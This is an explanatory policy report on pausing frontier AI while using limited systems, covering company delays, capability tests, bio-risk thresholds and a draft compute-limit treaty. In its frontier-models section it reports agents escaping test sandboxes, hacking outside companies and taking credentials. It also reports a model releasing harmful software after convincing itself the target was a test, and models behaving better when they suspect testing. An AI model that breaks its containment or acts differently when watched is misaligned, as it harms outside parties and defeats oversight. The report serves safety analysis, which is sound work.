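# Using Limited AI to Improve Living Standards During a Pause in Frontier Development

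## What would stop in a pause and what would continue

A pause in frontier AI development is a halt to building AI models more capable than those that already exist. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, and in 2026 they write software, answer medical questions and work through long computer tasks with little supervision. Several proposals would stop companies from building stronger models but allow continued use of limited systems, which fall below the forbidden level because they are older, narrower or less autonomous. Doctors, teachers, scientists and businesses would keep using these, perhaps far more than they do now, while researchers work on making stronger AI safe. In early December 2026 there was no coordinated pause, meaning one that several companies or states have agreed on and can check. Individual companies had paused, and two government-backed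 agreements existed that fall well short of a halt.

### Training, post-training and inference

Developers train a model by running an enormous computation over text and other data to set its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it. The first stage, pretraining, takes the most time and money and gives the model its basic abilities, as UA.News explained in *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Post-training is further training of an existing model. It is often reinforcement learning, in which developers score the model's attempts at a task and adjust the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Inference means running the finished model to get an answer, without changing the parameters.

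Pretraining is like surveying a country and printing a road map, which is slow, expensive and done once per edition. Post-training is like an editor adding bridge heights for lorry drivers. Inference is like a driver using the map to find a hospital, which doesn't change the map however often she does it. If the surveyors all stopped work, the printed maps would still be usable, though they would become outdated as new roads opened.

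The same holds for a chatbot. Somebody who asks Claude, the American company Anthropic's model, about a drug interaction needs only inference, which can continue when all training has stopped. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, and its customers kept their service. The technology blog Tech Trenches pointed out in *Same Song, New Ticker* that Anthropic even released two models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, during the delay.

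Engineers can often get better results from a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each problem or by connecting it to databases and other software. A ban on all training would therefore freeze models' parameters but not completely freeze their abilities. A ban on pretraining alone would allow more improvement, since developers could also keep improving their existing models through post-training.

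### Why recursive self-improvement is the main target

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. A company uses its newest model to write training code, design experiments and read the results. The next model arrives sooner and does the same work better, so the one after that arrives sooner still. If this continues, there is less time to check each new model, even as the models become harder to check.

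In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave as his first reason for slowing down that AI had advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provided some outside evidence for this after reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, as WPXI reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR's researchers believed that AI's help explained much of the speedup. The estimate covers one company and one kind of task, and the explanation is the researchers' judgement, but they had access that few outsiders get.

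Self-improvement can happen through inference as well as training, so a rule that only forbids large training runs would still let a company use its current model to prepare the next one for the end of the pause. Recent proposals therefore also restrict what a company may do with a finished model. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Research on safety and security is exempt. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). UA.News reported that Amodei also wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait roughly 60 to 90 days when its new model is significantly more powerful.

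Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants a complete halt, thinks the voluntary wait is almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposed that self-improving AI might need six more generations of Claude to reach the level that worries him, in which case the waits would total twelve weeks. Tech Trenches objected that Anthropic itself draws the line between the capabilities research it forbids and the safety research it allows.

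### Three arrangements that people confuse

People who want to stop building stronger AI and use what exists may have different plans. In the simplest plan, nobody trains stronger general models, while hospitals, schools and firms adopt the ones already on the market. Further gains then come from diffusion, the spread of an existing technology into everyday use. A hospital might use a 2026 model for discharge letters and insurance forms, and ten years later it would be running much the same model with better software around it.

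Others would stop general models but let laboratories keep training specialist models, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins, which are each built for a single domain and weak outside it. Under this approach, a hospital's chatbot would stop improving, while the tools chemists use to design the hospital's drugs would continue to improve. It would be hard to tell a specialist model from a general one, especially if medical projects get permission for large training runs and other developers start to describe their work as medical.

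Under a rising capability ceiling, general models keep improving. The parties agree on a maximum level of ability, hold there until they are satisfied with the safety measures, and then raise the maximum together. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, proposed something like this on 30 November 2026. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, as NDTV Profit reported in *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it, as Diario TI noted in *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto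 puede superar la IA a las personas*. Amodei's preferred law is closer to this plan than to a freeze, since it would block the training or deployment of models above certain thresholds only where safety had not kept up.

For all three plans, it is unclear how much of AI's benefit is available below the forbidden level, at what risk, and for how long. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, but he means AI that keeps improving, and his forecast is no basis for estimating what a frozen 2026 model would do for medicine. The risk depends on where the parties set the level, because a system capable enough to help a biologist or a programmer may also help a criminal. How long the benefits would last is harder to judge. Hospitals and firms take years to adopt a technology, so a frozen model could yield new gains for a long time before they decline. Over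 the same years, better chips and algorithms would make the forbidden level cheaper to reach and the pause harder to maintain.

### From the 2023 letter to "Pacing the Frontier"

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The laboratories carried on. Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense at the time, because the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the coming dangers. He thinks the models of 2026 are well worth studying, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He wants the time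 for safety research, whereas some people who supported a pause in 2023 wanted it so that legislators could catch up.

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked other firms, employees of the leading AI laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 of them signed, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They believed that their companies were close to automating AI research, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling its pace. They wanted to be able to slow down if necessary, but did not call for a stop (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). They agreed on little else. Danny Sawyer of Google said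 deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but he signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

Amodei, who had also signed, published his essay on 12 September. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Altman and Elon Musk supported the call the same day. Amodei wrote explicitly that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

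In November, Amodei (2026) was blunter, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe AI is possible. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, asked how much of this depends on the first reason. If a pause bound every relevant party, authoritarian states could not use it to get ahead, and Amodei's case would have to rest on the benefits and on his confidence that companies can build AI safely. He has not said whether he would accept a pause on those terms.

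### Pauses by one company, and a pause by all

OpenAI stopped some of its own work twice in 2026. After the July break-ins, it paused reinforcement learning and work on Astra, its next-generation model, and slowed other development, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. In September, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, which the company said came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit.

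Anthropic's delay differs because, according to Amodei, no incident prompted it. The company wanted to protect its models better from theft and improve their alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what people intend. Dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities work to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following. UA.News reported that smaller-scale research continues and will make up for some of the lost time.

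Anthropic's delay to pretraining is probably real, but outsiders cannot measure it. Amodei calls six weeks substantial, given that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The blog still accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic disclosed one of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

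In a coordinated pause, rival companies would all stop, and someone outside the companies would check that they had. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and its technical lead to rivals that carry on. The title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) refers to this problem, in which every laboratory might prefer a general slowdown but still be afraid to go first. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Governments have the same difficulty, and President Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, as Homeland Security News Wire noted in *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*.

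American companies also face a legal obstacle. The law firm Holland & Knight warned that competitors who agree to slow the development of their products may be breaking the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, and that existing exemptions protect them only in part. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to reduce the quality of their products and slow their improvement, according to *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety.

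### Agreements in force in December 2026

Neither of the two agreements that governments had backed by early December would stop a training run. On 25 September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and planned their next exchange for November. The official passages in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are about talks and set no limit on what anyone may build. They differ mainly in vocabulary, since the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", for AI in general.

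Four days later OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, set up internal teams to do this, bring in outside assessors and report the findings to a board committee. The commitments are voluntary, and the Center for AI Safety judged that they go little further than the companies' earlier promises. It saw more potential in a provision for regular meetings on safety standards, which might let the companies discuss the pace of development without breaking antitrust law.

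On 3 December, administration officials and the companies agreed on deadlines, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies are to have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Anthropic plans to begin its postponed pretraining run in January 2027, unless it decides its safety work needs more time.

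## Which systems count as limited, and what risks they still carry

Pausing only some AI systems requires a way to decide which ones to stop. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposed a test based on three properties. Autonomy is a system's ability to act without supervision. Generality is the range of tasks it can do, including tasks nobody trained it for. Intelligence is how well it does them. Aguirre thinks the greatest danger comes from systems that are high in all three. Only humans have had that combination so far, and he believes machines with more of it than humans could replace people outright and would be beyond human control.

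Aguirre uses the term "tool AI" for systems that lack autonomy, intelligence or generality, and he wants companies to keep building them. An auction-bidding program counts as a tool because it acts on its own but is neither clever nor versatile. AlphaGo counts because it plays the board game Go better than any human but does nothing else. Aguirre accepts that tools can be dangerous. He compares them to a chainsaw, which can maim its owner, and the forbidden kind of system to a pet tiger, which can also decide to do so.

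In Aguirre's scheme, the rules tighten as a system becomes strong in more of the three properties. Developers could freely train a system that is strong in one, though national authorities might ask for a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough, before anybody used it. For a system strong in two, developers would have to register the training and pass independent audits. A system strong in all three would need government approval before training began, and its developers would be liable for any harm it did, even if they had not been careless. They would also have to guarantee that the risk of major harm stayed below a set level, by giving a probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Aguirre accepts that engineers can currently prove only simple properties of short programs, so nobody could give such a guarantee for a large language model.

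### Four systems put to the test

Aguirre himself classified protein-structure predictors and self-driving cars. The ratings for the other two systems below follow from his definitions.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| Self-driving car | Strong | Weak | Strong, if it drives as well as an expert |
| Medical chatbot built on a 2026 frontier model | Weak as a product, perhaps strong as a model | Strong | Strong |
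| Agent that plans and orders laboratory experiments | Depends on how closely a scientist checks it | Depends on the model inside it | Strong |

Protein predictors are easy to classify as limited. AlphaFold, the best known, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, and a person decides what to do with the result. Training it took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4.

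Aguirre treats the self-driving car as autonomous and narrow, and would leave it under existing regulation. But he defines strong intelligence as expert-level performance at whatever a system does best, so a car that drives as well as a professional would be strong in two properties, autonomy and intelligence, and would need registration and audits. It also isn't obviously narrow, since reliable driving, as Aguirre concedes, takes extensive knowledge of the world. For example, a driver who sees a ball roll into the road expects a child to follow it, which takes knowledge of more than steering.

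Aguirre counts a system as strongly autonomous if people can easily make it carry out long tasks alone. A medical chatbot that only answers patients' questions may meet this definition, because the model inside it may be the same one that writes software for hours when a programmer connects it to other tools. If a regulator tests only the product, the chatbot passes, and a customer may then turn it into an agent. Testing the model instead would put most chatbots built on frontier models in the strictest category. Aguirre warned that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

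Whether the laboratory agent counts as limited depends on his phrase "significant human oversight". A chemist who reads each proposed experiment before the agent orders the materials is still in charge of the work, but one who approves forty orders with one click every morning is hardly in charge, although the records would show human approval for every order. The test sets no numerical threshold between the two cases, so an inspector would have to watch how the laboratory works.

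Aguirre also says an AI system with expert knowledge of virology should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive. This exception doesn't follow from his three properties. He worries about what a person might do with such a system, since it isn't going to escape anyone's control.

### Safe against what?

The three properties mainly measure whether people might lose control of a system. A limited system can also speed up AI research or help someone do deliberate harm, and evidence that it is safe in one of these respects is not evidence that it is safe in the others.

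Specialist biology models are limited but may still be dangerous. In the trade publication Forkast, Park (2026) reported that researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute had used their Evo models to design working viral genomes. A model of this kind makes no plans and can't write the code to train its successor, so it poses little risk in those two respects, but the risk that someone could use it to make a biological weapon is potentially large. A programming model trained without biology data would be little use to somebody making such a weapon, but a company could run it throughout a pause to prepare the next generation of models.

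Anthropic already judges these risks separately. It rated the risk of Claude Opus 5 acting against its developers' intentions as very low and found that the model did not cross the company's threshold for automated AI research. But it treated the model as able to help people make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic thought Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, would give limited help to people who could not otherwise make such weapons. The risk of Sonnet 5 acting against its developers' intentions was still very low, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Anthropic also treats AI research as a separate danger when it filters requests. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, the filters on Claude Fable 5 respond to biology, cybersecurity and the development of frontier models. The reviewer suspected that the filter on frontier development partly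 protects Anthropic from competitors.

The risk from AI research is the hardest to measure, because a model that can't replace one engineer may still make a thousand engineers faster. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 well below its human engineers at automated research. METR estimated that AI made the whole company's work about 1.9 times as fast, and perhaps as much as three times. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi used this estimate to dispute Anthropic's decision that the later Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its research threshold, although the estimate refers to an unreleased model of similar ability. For a pause, the speed of the whole company is the better measure. If a permitted model doubled the pace of research, its users would come out of a two-year pause with up to four years' worth of ideas, provided they could test them without large training runs.

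### The frontier models of 2026

In March 2025, Aguirre wrote that tool AI was probably manageable if it stayed close to the most advanced systems of the day, and if people had the will to manage it and could coordinate (*Engineering the future*, the web version of a chapter of Keep The Future Human). A plan to freeze today's models relies on a similar judgement about much stronger systems.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. Agents running these models escaped their isolated test environment and got into parts of OpenAI's research network, then into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They took login credentials and a limited amount of private data. Nobody had told them to attack either company; they were looking for a way to pass the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident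 and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model caused most of the damage. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to see their full ability, but a hospital using GPT-5.6 Sol would have had them in place, which counts in the model's favour. However, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 problems in the test, and 93% of the problems that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked. This is less reassuring for hospitals and laboratories, because medical researchers would also give agents problems that may have no solution.

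OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had already missed several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis of the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at the week from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

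Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations. A setup mistake had left the models connected to the internet although they had been told they were not, so they took real companies for part of the exercise. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the three models responded differently as evidence mounted that the targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, persuaded itself that it wasn't, and released harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. The newest, an internal research model, concluded that its target was real and stopped, although Anthropic thought it should have stopped sooner. Anthropic considers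 the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and says its normal safeguards would have blocked all of this behaviour.

OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was more capable still. On 1 September the company rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. With the right tools and access, a Critical model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later OpenAI released the model with stronger protections, and its *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company has broadly deployed. A pause that froze general models as they stood in December 2026 would leave Astra in use, even though it is probably strong in all three properties as Aguirre defines them.

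### Which generation to freeze

Older models are less capable of doing harm, but some of them also behave worse, so going back a generation or two may not be the safest choice. Anthropic tested its models on more than 1,800 problems in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment), where a model could solve most of the problems only by breaking out. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of cases, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). OpenAI found something similar when GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, tried to reach forbidden decoy systems in 56% of tests, while Astra kept to its task, as reported in The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*.

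Both sets of figures come from companies testing their own products, and Anthropic warned that its three real incidents were too few to establish a trend. If the trend is real, a government mainly worried about criminals would prefer to freeze at the models of early 2026, which are weaker tools for an attacker, while one mainly worried about agents that ignore their limits might prefer those of November. Going back to 2023 would reduce both risks, since models then could barely carry out a plan, but it would also give up most of what makes AI agents useful.

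Allowing a system is also harder to reverse than holding it back. Aguirre points out that a system is extremely difficult to withdraw once it is in use and others have copied its abilities. If developers have published a model's parameters, anyone who downloaded them can keep running the model and can probably remove its safety measures. A pause could therefore prevent stronger models, but it could only partly remove the ones already in circulation.

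### Studying and repairing a fixed set of models

Supporters of a freeze can reply that engineers would have years to make the permitted models safer. New models now arrive every few months, and researchers have to start again before they have understood the last one. Anthropic's short delay gives some idea of what engineers could do with more time. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company's engineers have repaired over 18,000 security flaws in its own systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

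A freeze would also help defenders by giving them time to fix the flaws that existing models can find. Mozilla has used successive Claude models to find security flaws in its Firefox browser, and one of its engineers told Help Net Security that each round left fewer and subtler flaws to find. Even so, Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as many as its predecessor. If Mythos 5.2 were the last model, Mozilla could eventually fix nearly every flaw the model can find, and a criminal with the same model would have little left to use against Firefox. If a stronger model arrived every few months, there would always be more flaws to find. The argument is weaker for hospitals and small firms, which often run old software that nobody updates.

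The rules of the pause would also have to allow the repair. Companies correct a model's behaviour largely through post-training, so a ban on all training would leave Mythos 5's bad behaviour uncorrected, and engineers could only add filters and monitoring around the model. If the pause permits post-training for safety, somebody has to check that companies don't use it to make the models more capable.

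Years of testing may also give false comfort, because models can recognise a test. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. Some of the fall from 39% to 3.1% could therefore reflect models that behave well because they suspect a test. Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake in the real incident by taking the real world for a test, and any harm from that kind of mistake occurs outside the laboratory.

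Besides testing its models, Anthropic monitors them during training, reviews records of its own staff's use, and studies what happens inside them. A long freeze would strengthen these other methods most, since researchers would build up years of records of one model doing ordinary work and could compare them with its test results. They might still miss misbehaviour that appears only in rare circumstances.

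### How much the models help with biological weapons

The best direct evidence on novices comes from a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026). The trial gave 153 beginners a series of laboratory tasks. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% finished the whole series, compared with 6.6% of the others, or four people compared with five if the groups were about equal in size. The models did not noticeably help beginners finish, but with so few finishers the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also used models that are now more than a year old and did not test people who already have scientific training.

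Anthropic's judgements of its 2026 models, which use two thresholds, are less comforting. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A CB-2 model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but fell short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty". It had reached the same verdict on Mythos 5, but said the verdict was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced groups.

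The trial's results are consistent with Anthropic's cautious judgement on CB-1, because the trial measured what beginners achieved in the lab with older models and the judgement was about newer ones.

The evidence on CB-2 comes mainly from exercises with experts. Graders estimated that expert teams using Mythos 5.2 would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their reports without it, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overrated how new an idea was. thezvi agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 but complained that the company had never said what result would have changed its mind. In an outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, MCNAIR noted that Anthropic depends on these labour-intensive exercises and said it knew of no new automated test for CB-2 since May.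 A freeze at the level of Mythos 5.2 would probably stop short of CB-2, but the margin is unknown.

### Different access for different users

Companies have responded by giving different people different versions of the same model. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, for example, share one underlying model. Anybody can use Fable, but its filters block most biology research and high-risk cybersecurity work. Organisations that want Mythos must apply to a verification programme for life sciences or cybersecurity. OpenAI runs a similar scheme for selected institutions. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says the company's standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers with good purposes.

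Restricting access to approved users makes the models less useful for everyone else. When Fable blocks a biology question, the older Opus 5 answers it instead, so the user usually still gets a reply, but a worse one. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, the company would keep biologists and chemists on its Opus models for the time being because Fable blocked professional questions about biology and drug development. A university with lawyers and a biosafety committee can apply for better access, but a doctor in a small clinic or a patient reading about her own rare disease probably can't. OpenAI's cyber safeguards on Astra can also interrupt people whose work has nothing to do with cybersecurity. They may stop a long task by mistake, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and there is no way to request a review first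 when software uses the model directly.

These drawbacks have been shrinking. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, while still barring fields such as virology and toxicology. Biology blocks fell by another 40% or so between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, and Anthropic says the newer filters are just as robust. Engineers could keep improving filters during a pause, since they can do so without making the main model more capable.

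Vetting can fail too, because a qualified scientist may be the one who poses the risk. In September, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). Developers can also leave filters off. Anthropic left its biological-weapons filters off for 11 months, across 133 million exchanges between its models and contractors, according to Constantin's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

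## Training limits with exemptions for medicine and other safe uses

Regulators often can't classify an AI system by its autonomy, generality and intelligence until someone has built it. The amount of computation used in training is an easier measure to use, because developers can estimate it before they start. It is counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles that would impose a limit of this kind. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The treaty would start with the United States and China and could last for decades. Scher and colleagues also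 want people to keep the benefits of existing AI, and the draft includes an exemption for medical technology.

### Four numerical limits

Scher and colleagues would forbid any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and below 10²² anyone could train a model without approval. Models that already exist when the treaty takes effect could receive up to 10²³ FLOP of further training, again with monitoring above 10²². Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be kept at a declared site under inspection. The H100 is an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres in 2025, when 16 of them cost about $500,000.

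These limits are far below the frontier. About 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, beginning with GPT-4, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). People could keep using all of them, since the limits apply to training.

MIRI's team would rather limit what a model can do, but developers only learn what a model can do after training it. The team therefore proposes limits on training computation, though it admits in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs. It compares setting the limits to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and so it chose low ones. A training run at the forbidden level would cost only about a million dollars. The team calls the thresholds guesses that negotiators could change, but it has kept them so far, in the May 2026 summary and in the conference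 version that Scher and colleagues published that July.

The limit on clusters supports the limits on training. An H100 can do 990 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format that the draft uses as its standard, so 16 of them running at half that rate do about 7.9 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Somebody with 16 undeclared H100s could therefore pass the approval threshold of 10²² FLOP in about 15 days, but would need about four years to reach the prohibition threshold of 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues give 7.3 days and two years because they assume an 8-bit format, in which the chip is twice as fast.

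The cluster limit protects less against retraining existing models. By the same calculation, 16 H100s reach 10²³ FLOP in about five months, or in two and a half with the 8-bit format. A group that had downloaded an open model could exceed the post-training limit within a year without declaring any chips.

### A medical model seeks approval

Suppose some Canadian hospitals want a model that predicts, from a patient's DNA and medical records, which drugs will harm the patient. It would have 8 billion parameters and train on 2 trillion tokens, the small pieces into which developers split data. The usual estimate of training computation, which *C3P* (2026) applies to models of bacterial genes, is six operations per parameter for each token. Running the token through the model takes about two of these, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four. The hospitals' model would therefore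 need 9.6 × 10²² operations (FLOP), which is in the range that requires approval. Training would take less than five days on 512 rented H100s running at half their maximum speed.

The approval could take much longer. Canada would have to report the run in advance to the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's inspectorate, and give its inspectors access to all the training code and data, including patients' records. The inspectors could read the records at the data centre or through a secure system, under supervision and with a log of what they opened, and the rules would protect the records against copying. If the hospitals didn't give enough access, the body could refuse to approve the run.

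Inspectors would next compare the code with a list of approved techniques. The list covers network design, training algorithms and data preparation, and a technique invented after the treaty would be on it only if the body had added it. An American and a Chinese inspector would then both have to be present at the data centre and approve the run in writing. Either could refuse or demand changes, and Article IV gives them no deadline.

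During training, the body could ask for checkpoints (saved copies of the unfinished model) and stop the run if it found worrying abilities. It could also test the finished model to see whether the treaty's limits were still low enough.

This is a lot of supervision for five days of computing, and privacy law might prevent the hospitals from showing identifiable records to foreign officials. The hospitals might do better to adapt an existing model. With 10²² FLOP, which requires no approval, they could further train an open model of 100 billion parameters on about 17 billion tokens. That is very roughly 125,000 books, far more text than the textbooks and guidelines of any one medical speciality contain.

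### What the exemption allows

Under the fourth paragraph of Article IV, the Technical Body may make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its Director-General considers safe. The body could presume approval for medical training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. It could also allow medical runs above 10²⁴ FLOP under its oversight, and the paragraph sets no upper limit on them.

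The United States and China could each veto an exemption. They would be the first members of the treaty's Executive Council, which appoints and can recall the Director-General. Either government could therefore stop a Brazilian institute from training a very large model for vaccine design, even if the Technical Body's experts were satisfied.

The wording also leaves it unclear how much the exemption would help the Canadian hospitals. Only the Technical Body would presume approval, and the run would also need the signatures of the American and Chinese inspectors. If the inspectors kept full discretion, the hospitals would gain little. The paragraph also doesn't mention the separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on retraining existing models, so a hospital couldn't be sure of getting permission to adapt a frontier model beyond that limit. Scher and colleagues left many such details to later annexes.

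### Which biology models already exceed the limits

Most specialist models in biology are small. Training AlphaFold took roughly 10²⁰ FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. *ProtModernBERT* (2026) gives estimates of about 10²¹ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP for three protein models, ESM2-150M, AMPLIFY-120M and ProtBERT. Anyone could train these models without approval.

The largest models that learn general patterns from huge collections of biological sequences are above the forbidden level. Biohub's *ESM3* reports that its protein model, with 98 billion parameters, took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. For two DNA models, training compute can be roughly estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of nucleotides, the letters of DNA, in the training data. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9 trillion nucleotides, according to NVIDIA, which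 helped to build it, so the estimate is about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models* reports that EDEN has 28 billion parameters and learned from 9.7 trillion nucleotides, which gives about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Model | Subject | Training computation (FLOP) | Status of an equally large new run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM2-150M | Proteins | About 10²¹ | Free |
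| ProtBERT | Proteins | 6 × 10²¹ | Free |
| ESM3 | Proteins | Over 10²⁴ | Forbidden without an exemption |
| EDEN | DNA | About 1.6 × 10²⁴ | Forbidden without an exemption |
| Evo 2 | DNA | About 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Forbidden without an exemption |

Scientists could keep using ESM3, EDEN and Evo 2, but anyone training a successor of the same size would need an exemption. Negotiators could instead raise the general limit to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would be enough to train any of the three. However, the limit would apply to every kind of model, and DeepSeek-V3, a general model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about that much compute to train. Raising the limit for everyone would therefore help biologists but also weaken the restrictions on general AI.

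It is less clear how much science would lose if the Technical Body refused. The research institute Epoch AI finds that the top protein language models, such as the ESM series, use about ten times as much computation as the top models that predict a specific property, such as AlphaFold. *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics* (2026) points to evidence that small models trained for one task often beat large genomic models, and are also cheaper and more convenient.

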